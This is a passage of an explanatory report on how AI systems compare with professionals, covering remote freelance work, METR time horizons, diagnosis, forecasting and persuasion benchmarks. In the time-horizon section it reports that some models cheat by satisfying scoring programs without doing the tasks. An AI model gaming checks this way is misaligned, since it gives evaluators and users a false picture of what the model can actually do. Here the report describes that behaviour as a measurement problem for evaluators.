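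| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* both give 15.8% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave 16.1%, based on only the 218 projects evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the unscored projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The November figures come from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the 10 November leaderboard. Anthropic's product page also gives 41.3%.

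According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center says that the best rate doubles every three months. This fits the record so far, since the rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which is about four doublings. It can double only once more, because it can't exceed 100%. Progress has also been uneven, with most of the latest gain coming from a single model, since Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%.

The test conditions changed too. In the first round, one scaffold stopped after an hour by default, and systems spent an average of $2.34 per project and never more than $30. By July, the Center had switched to its more elaborate scaffold with a critic agent, allowed far more time, raised the spending cap to at least $50 per project, and provided a powerful graphics processor where needed. Its July results in the new setup cover only the three new models, so they don't show how much an older model would have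 gained. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also had the new setup and reached only 6.3% and 8.3%, so better conditions alone can't explain Fable 5's 15.8%, let alone 41.3%.

Nobody has tested whether a competent freelancer would score 100% on these projects. The freelancers chose which past work to offer, and the researchers kept only work that a reasonable client would accept. Another freelancer given the same brief might do worse. METR's maintainers, for example, accepted only 68% of human-written code that their projects had already merged. If judges accepted 70% of a second freelancer's projects, Fable 5.2's 41% success rate would be 59% of the human rate.

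Even so, judges rejected more than half of Fable 5.2's work, so it would equal that second freelancer only if they rejected as much of the freelancer's. With 240 projects, the margin of error on its score is about six percentage points either way. So on these projects the best system probably still falls short of Reading 3, which requires AI to do most whole projects as well as the median professional.

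A client could still save money by trying the AI first and hiring a freelancer only when it fails. At Fable 5.2's success rate, this pays off on a $200 project if running the AI and checking its work cost less than about $83 in total, provided the client can accept the delay.

### How AI versions fall short

One client wanted to redesign the bathroom of an apartment and try out different furniture layouts. The files included a scanned plan, photos and measurements. The brief asked for:

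- a clean digital tracing of the plan, drawn to scale
- three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic pictures and the 3D model behind them
- six furniture layouts with dimensions
- plans of the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation for the chosen layout

GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who wanted to see the room from another angle would have had nothing usable. Fable 5 produced the most accurate plan and the most detailed model of the three systems, but the Center judged that its work would not have passed as finished either.

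Many failures in the first round were cruder. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons judges gave in about 400 evaluations. About 46% of the AI versions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent from one file to the next. Some had several faults. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house looked different from one view to the next. By July the faults could be subtler. Fable 5's engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the Center considered the prongs holding the stone unprofessional.

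The early successes were mostly in sound, images and text. AI systems made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed logos and advertisements, wrote reports, and programmed interactive charts. These projects also tended to be cheaper than the rest. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 in total, or about 1.2% of the value of the whole set.

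### Automated judges and long projects

Human judging is expensive, so the Center built an AI judge that opens both versions in the appropriate software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned it on four earlier models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human judges' 3.3%. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.3%. The AI judge overstated the new models' success by factors of about 2.9 and 2.3, although it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

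The Center's explanation is that judging this work requires the same skill with professional software that the AI workers lack. A judge has to open the 3D model to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture is fake. Another possible reason is that the July models revised their work until an AI critic approved it, which may have made it more convincing to an AI judge than to a client. Either way, a success rate from an automated judge isn't comparable with the 41.3% from human judges.

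The Center also found that success did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything rose slightly. This is a problem for using time horizons here, because they summarise a system's ability by the length of task it can complete, which relies on longer tasks being harder.

This result is less certain than the one about automated judges. GPT-5.5 succeeded on only about 15 projects and Opus 4.8 on about 20, so a moderate decline in success on longer projects could easily go unnoticed. The freelancers also reported their own hours, often in round numbers, and 16% of the projects have no recorded time. Still, the MIT study found only a small decline with task length, so length is unlikely to be the main reason AI fails on the index.

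### Agents' Last Exam

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released another test of long professional work, Agents' Last Exam, in June 2026. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes a version with 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry. A task might require the AI system to lay out a circuit board from a wiring diagram, work out why a company's payment software is failing, or calculate legal fees from a billing register under a jurisdiction's rules. A program, instead of a human judge, scores the work by fixed rules against a reference result that the researchers keep hidden.

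The program calculates a pass rate, which counts only tasks that the system completed fully, and a score, which gives partial credit. In late November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a pass rate of 45.9% and a score of 77.4%. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. Only four tasks separated first place from fourth, so the order could easily change on another set of tasks.

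The original exam grouped its tasks into tiers by difficulty. Soon after Fable 5's release, Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reported that the model had passed none of the tasks in the hardest tier. Much better systems have since come out, but Snorkel AI doesn't separate the newer results by tier, so those results don't show how much of the progress was on the hardest tasks.

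Snorkel AI lists no human score either, so the pass rates don't show how AI compares with professionals. An electronics engineer might pass the circuit-board task and fail the brain-imaging ones, and even specialists might miss details the program checks in their own field. The exam is better evidence of how often AI does most of a job without finishing it correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon earned more than three quarters of the available credit but completed fewer than half the tasks.

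### Why GPT-5.2 scored 71% on one test and 2.5% on the other

Judges rated 70.9% of GPT-5.2's work on GDPval as good as or better than a professional's. On the Remote Labor Index, Scale Labs lists the same model at 2.5% with medium reasoning (six projects completed) and 2.1% with the default setting (five projects). Ties on GDPval can't explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 won 49.8% of its comparisons outright, about 20 times its success rate on the index.

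The early scaffold may have held GPT-5.2 back, but GPT-5.5 had almost as large a gap, scoring 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the index with the improved scaffold. The human standard is also unlikely to explain the gap. OpenAI selected GDPval's professionals strictly, whereas the index's freelancers were probably not an elite group, since their work took over 6,000 hours and was worth about $144,000, or at most $24 an hour.

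The mix of work has better evidence behind it. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories from the index because AI could already do many of those projects. GDPval, by contrast, has many tasks that consist of research and writing. Suppose that writing made up a quarter of freelance projects, and that GPT-5.2 did 70% of it to a professional standard. Its success rate across all the projects would then be

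0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 2.5% ≈ 19%.

The quarter is hypothetical, but the example shows how much the choice of categories can affect the result. The researchers also left out projects that require teamwork or talking to the client, which may be harder for AI. The index could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate for remote work in general.

Much of the remaining work is visual and involves many files, which probably explains part of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues found that systems often could not check their own work or correct mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where someone has to look at the result or try it out. A year later, Welingelichte Kringen still listed building plans and 3D houses among the hardest projects, because their many files have to match. This evidence comes from failed projects. Nobody has tested a system on the same project with and without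 the visual parts, so it is hard to separate the difficulty of visual work from that of architecture or game design.

However, visual work can't be the only reason for low scores on professional work. Snorkel AI also publishes results for MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which the AI builds a financial model in a spreadsheet, with no video or 3D design. The best score was 15.8%, by GPT-6 Astra. The published results again include no human score, so the tasks may simply be very hard.

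Missing instructions can't explain much of the difference between the two scores. Mazeika and colleagues kept a project only if the brief and files contained everything needed to complete it, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe the tasks in both tests as well defined and relatively self-contained. Real clients often leave things out, which is a reason to expect worse results in an ordinary job. Brand and Burnham conclude that even high scores on these tests would not imply that AI could automate a digital profession from end to end.

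The scoring bar needs more care, because the two tests are more alike here than they first appear. Both compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success. The difference is that a GDPval judge can prefer a report despite a mistake in it, whereas one unusable file can fail a whole project on the index. Suppose that a project has 20 parts, that all of them must be right, and that the AI gets each part right independently with the same probability. The chance of completing the project is then

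- 0.83²⁰ ≈ 2.4% if it gets 83% of the parts right
- 0.96²⁰ ≈ 44% if it gets 96% right.

A fairly small improvement on each part could thus produce a rise like the one from 2.5% to 41.3%. Agents' Last Exam provides some support for this. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model run with reasoning turned off, scored 26.5% with partial credit but fully completed only 5.7% of the tasks. Its partial-credit score was almost five times its pass rate, while Gemini 4 Carbon's was less than twice its pass rate.

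Epoch AI has run similar tests on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about two thirds of the requirements on average. When Hong tested six models in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The tasks also require the AI to gather its own context, so strict scoring is not the only possible reason for these results.

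But if all-or-nothing scoring were the main cause, longer projects should fail more often, because they usually have more parts. In July, the Center found no such pattern. The mix of work, including its visual side, is therefore the best-supported explanation, though the scoring probably contributed.

The two kinds of test also rank two more recent models differently. Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects on the index as Opus 5.5, but thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. A stricter pass mark would lower both models' scores but wouldn't normally reverse their order. The two tests therefore seem to measure partly different abilities, although the judges' preferences could also explain Opus 5.5's small lead on GDPval-AA.

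## Task length, time budgets and reliability

On the Remote Labor Index, AI systems did not fail more often on the projects that took freelancers longest. They do fail more often on longer software tasks, and METR uses this pattern to measure a system's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

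A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and set out the method's three steps.

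1. **Timing people.** METR hires specialists with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR keeps only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.)
2. **Running the AI.** The system gets the same instructions and attempts each task several times. A program decides whether each attempt succeeded.
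3. **Fitting a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones.

If p is the chance that the system succeeds on a task that takes people t minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable system has a higher curve, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the odds are even, so both sides equal zero, and the 80% horizon is the value at which the odds are four to one.

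### The main values

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

METR published an update on 20 November 2026 with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The newest estimate is second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon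 now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon would grow about tenfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with a little over threefold at the older one.

METR's estimate of a model's horizon can also change when METR changes the tasks, even if the model stays the same. Its first estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR then corrected a modelling error in March, and by April its estimate for GPT-5 was the three hours that Lee reports.

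### From 50% to 99%

An employer would rarely be satisfied with work that succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizon on the original suite as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the whole curve of success rate against task length.

The first horizon is 10.7 times the second, or about 3.42 doublings. Over that distance the log odds rise from 0 to log 4, which is about 1.386, so

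β = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405.

This means that halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.5. A 99% success rate requires odds of 99 to 1, whose logarithm is 4.595. Getting there takes 4.595 / 0.405 ≈ 11.3 halvings, and

289 minutes / 2^11.3 ≈ 0.11 minutes ≈ 7 seconds.

Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of only seven seconds of human working time, a figure that should not be taken literally because it is about 240 times shorter than the 80% horizon. The original suite included tasks of a few seconds, but it could not establish a 99% success rate on them. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight runs per task, and a model with a true success rate of 95% on a task would get a perfect score about two times in three.

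METR declines to publish a 99% horizon for related reasons. It would need many more very short tasks, for which human times are hard to measure, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, whereas METR assumes in its formula that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. The extrapolation from 27 minutes to seven seconds passes through that range, which is another reason to treat it with caution.

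Repeating the calculation with other published values shows how unstable the result is. The second and third rows use METR data as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 80% value for Mythos Preview comes from Naam's November 2026 blog post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| System and suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Extrapolated 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 7 seconds |
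| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 suite | about 4.9 h | 49 min | 46 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 suite | about 12 h | 70 min | 19 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview, January 2026 suite | at least 16 h | about 4 h | about 10 minutes |

On these figures Opus 4.6 would be less reliable than its predecessor on very short tasks, which is hard to believe.

A different curve gives another answer again. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether success decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time. On this view, every extra minute of human work brings the same risk of a fatal mistake. If h is the 50% horizon,

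p = 0.5^(t/h),

and the 99% horizon is always about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that is roughly four minutes. However, the same formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes on the original suite, and the measured value was 27. Opus 4.5 failed on short tasks more often than a constant risk per minute would explain.

The 99% horizon is therefore unknown, but every version of the calculation puts it at a tiny fraction of the 50% horizon. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the alarm over Mythos Preview's 16 hours because a graph of 50% success does not measure reliable performance. METR replies to such concerns that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, poor reliability delays dependable AI performance but does not prevent it. If the 99% horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the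 gap is a factor of 70, it would reach today's 50% horizon in about 22 months. A gap as large as the one in the first row would take more than three years to close.

### Whether repeated attempts help

A model with a 50% success rate tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. In METR's tests on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each attempt had been independent.

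This makes retrying less useful. Suppose that a firm lets a system attempt a two-hour task three times and can recognise a successful attempt. With independent attempts and an even chance on each, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and an even chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, the figure is

1/3 + (1/3 × 0.875) ≈ 62.5%.

If the firm can learn which kinds of task the system always gets right, it can use the system for those and get much higher reliability than the horizon suggests.

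### What a 16-hour horizon leaves out

A 16-hour horizon doesn't show that a system beats people at 16-hour tasks, because the calculation doesn't use the share of people who succeed. If half of METR's testers fail a task and the other half finish it in 16 hours, an AI system that succeeds half the time does as well as they do. If nine in ten testers had succeeded, the same system would have done much worse than they did, but its horizon would be the same.

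METR lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks, in some cases because too few people had succeeded, so it used a value supplied by an expert instead. Leaving out failed attempts can also make a task look shorter than it is, since the people who gave up might have needed much longer to finish.

The testers also knew little about the project they worked on. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. Naam reports estimates that someone who knows the field well could be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a 16-hour task might take a regular employee less than two hours.

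In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. Most of the testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they may have been faster than the median programmer. That would make the horizons too short and offset part of the effect of the testers' unfamiliarity with the work. Witkin's objection to the tasks is harder to answer. METR itself acknowledges that very few of them penalize mistakes and that none involve working with or competing against other agents. When mistakes aren't penalized, a system can break something, notice and try again, whereas an engineer who deletes a customer's records may not get a second attempt.

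The longest horizons also depend on very few tasks. METR's January suite raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but a month later, in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called the suite nearly saturated. To estimate a system's horizon, METR needs tasks that the system usually fails, and there were hardly any left. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours, and the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Lee gives 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

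Cheating also makes these estimates uncertain. Models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, so METR flags suspicious runs and has several people review them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. That roughly 24-fold difference is larger than a year's progress at the current rate.

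### Outside METR's software tasks

A single model's time horizon also varies with the kind of work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

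Tasks that require judgment seem to be among the hard ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from the November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are a small sample, but they test for a weakness that a suite with only automatic scoring would miss.

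AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks alone. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Applying METR's formula to the middle of those two ranges gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, far less than the working week that Faisal reports for Astra. The kind of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Doubling a task's length lowered their success rate by 11 percentage points.

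Naam concentrates on the 80% horizon, which he puts at about nine minutes for Google's internal work and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. These multiples are rough, since they compare company records with an extrapolation. Part of the gap must also come from how people's time is estimated, because the companies' researchers, unlike METR's testers, know the systems they work on. But even if that made the researchers ten times as fast, a gap of three or four times would remain, most likely because real tasks are less clearly specified and harder to check.

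This is evidence against Reading 3, the claim about whole projects. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its researchers would have succeeded at the same tasks in the estimated time. Research often fails, so their success rate may be well below 100%.

### The same budget for people and AI

METR made a more direct comparison in 2024 by giving AI agents and human experts the same time budgets on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. The agents did better with two hours for each problem, but the experts overtook them with longer budgets. The experts kept improving their solutions, while the agents gained much less from the extra time.

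Those agents are now obsolete, but METR has since found a similar pattern with newer ones by comparing spending instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it.

METR estimated how much human work it takes to make further progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. From interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model, METR concluded that each further 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

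Six AI models then tried to improve on a recent record, each with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human effort would improve it by about 4% at METR's estimated rate. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, enough to pay a person for about 22 hours.

So the older models had no advantage at any budget, and the newer ones had one only at small budgets. The crossover seems to be moving in AI's favour, but two models on one problem are thin evidence for a trend. METR also considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain. If that estimate includes early improvements, which were easier to find, it understates what people would cost starting from the record that the agents had to beat.

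## Studies that set AI against doctors, forecasters, persuaders and researchers

METR's comparison of spending covers a single problem in machine learning. Other teams have compared AI systems with practitioners on the same work in medicine, forecasting, persuasion and AI research. These studies resemble professional work more closely than exams do, although most teams had to simplify the work so that both sides could do it.

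### Medicine

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether doctors diagnose better when they can use GPT-4. In late 2023 they recruited 50 American physicians, nearly half of them still in training, and gave each an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Everyone could use the usual reference sources, such as Google and the medical guide UpToDate, and a random half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored all of these answers without knowing who had written them.

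Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which the researchers had not expected.

Goh and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the doctors working without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30. The interval is wide partly because the model answered only six cases, three times each. The researchers had refined the model's prompt, and a form with many boxes suits a language model, which can fill them all in within seconds, while the doctors took about nine minutes per case. More importantly, clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts, which a doctor at work has to get by questioning and examining the patient. Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify AI diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

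Nobody knows why access to GPT-4 helped so little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, notes that the trial did not test the proposed explanations, such as poor prompts or doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. In a sister trial with 92 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, doctors with GPT-4 did score higher than those without it on questions about managing patients' care.

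*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, describes an evaluation that gives less help than a written case summary does. The doctor or AI system has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order, with a running total of the cost for each case.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median of 12 years' experience) | 20% | $2,963 |
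| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, more accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a scaffold that makes a language model imitate a panel of clinical experts. Most of the lead over the doctors came from the model, since o3 alone was right in almost four out of five cases. The scaffold mainly saved money, as its cheaper version matched o3's accuracy at less than a third of the cost.

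The doctors' score of 20% is a poor guide to how they perform at work. The cases were unusually difficult, and the doctors could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues. In practice, a generalist could look up the symptoms or refer such a patient to a specialist.

Microsoft reported newer results in October 2026. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes them as peer-reviewed but still from a controlled simulation. *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026) gives MAI-DxO's accuracy as 83%, and *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that this was more than twice the accuracy of general physicians. The doctors must therefore have scored below 42%, but probably well above 20%, because "more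 than twice" would be an odd way to describe a fourfold lead.

A study published in *Science* in April 2026 compared diagnoses by OpenAI's o1 model and by doctors, using the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that both received the same information, including vital signs and a nurse's note. At triage, when a patient has just arrived, o1 was right 67% of the time and the doctors 50% to 55%. With more detailed information, o1 was right 82% of the time and the doctors 70% to 79%.

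The study had only 76 patients, so the lead at triage amounts to between 9 and 13 people. The later lead over the better doctor is about two people, which could easily be luck. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) explains that the comparison involved only two physicians, and that they and the model had only the written record, whereas a doctor on duty also sees and hears the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubts that the model would have done so well with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital. But o1 dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

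*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, a system from Google, with patients who had not yet been diagnosed rather than on old records. People with urgent complaints at a university's primary-care clinic described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat, and it suggested possible diagnoses. Its diagnoses and management plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although AMIE had no access to health records.

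The study was designed to test whether such a system is safe and workable in a clinic, and it calls for larger comparisons. Similar quality in a small trial doesn't prove that the two are equal. Still, this is the most realistic of the medical studies, and its result is much closer to a tie than those from Microsoft's simulation, where the AI led.

### Forecasting

Forecasting suits direct comparison better than medicine does, because events show which forecaster was right and forecasters normally work from news and data that a language model can also read. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test of probability forecasts on two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset questions" from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia, while "market questions" come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket, where people predict or bet on events.

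The scoring builds on the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the score is

(1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it does not.

Brier scores measure forecasting error, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The human standard is set by superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 points, and the institute extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026.

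*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reported that several systems had probably already caught up with superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

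The institute argues for parity because the scores are "statistically indistinguishable", with p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values mean only that the data cannot rule out equal accuracy. A slightly worse forecaster would get similar values if there were too few questions to reveal the difference. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

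The human score also dates from 2024, when the superforecasters made their predictions, and the latest models answered entirely different questions. The institute corrects for the difficulty of each set but acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss questions in teams, and teams do better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that they faced many questions under severe time limits. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but these conditions do differ from how superforecasters normally work.

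The company also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. It cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. *The copier line*, a reanalysis from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 entries scored worse than the market price they were given. A program that repeated the price would have beaten 84% of the entries on market questions.

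Another weakness is that the human score depends heavily on a small number of market questions. *The copier line* points out that ForecastBench gives market and dataset questions equal weight overall, although the superforecasters had only 57 market questions with known outcomes and 521 dataset questions. Each market question therefore counted about nine times as much as a dataset question, and a few surprising events could have changed the superforecasters' score noticeably.

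Between January and April 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus had ten of its professional forecasters and the leading AI bots (automated forecasting systems) answer the same 99 questions at the same time, on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and company listings. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and then combined each side's predictions into a team forecast.

The bot team scored −1.25 on average, where zero means equal performance and a negative score means the professionals did better. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow win could have been luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large leads in Metaculus's tournaments, but that argument is now out of date. However, combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots. In the individual ranking by total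 points, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the systems of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

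The cup is weaker evidence than the spring tournament. The human entrants competed for shares of a $5,000 prize and were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Entrants earned points for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which favors constantly updating every forecast, something software can do without getting tired. Ranks in a large field can also mislead. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot in an earlier cup finished 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but also 33rd among the 54 who forecast frequently. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares earlier successes of this kind to exhibition results.

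Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now equals or beats the top human forecasters on standard questions, but says nobody has shown this for some other kinds. One kind is conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Another kind is forecasts decades ahead, which are largely untested because researchers would have to wait that long for the answers.

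AI forecasts are much cheaper and faster than human ones. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### Persuasion

Human baselines often rely on poorly paid volunteers, which weakens them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) went to unusual lengths to avoid this problem in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

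The table shows the average shift in agreement that each group of people achieved, compared with the control group, and the AI's lead over each group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
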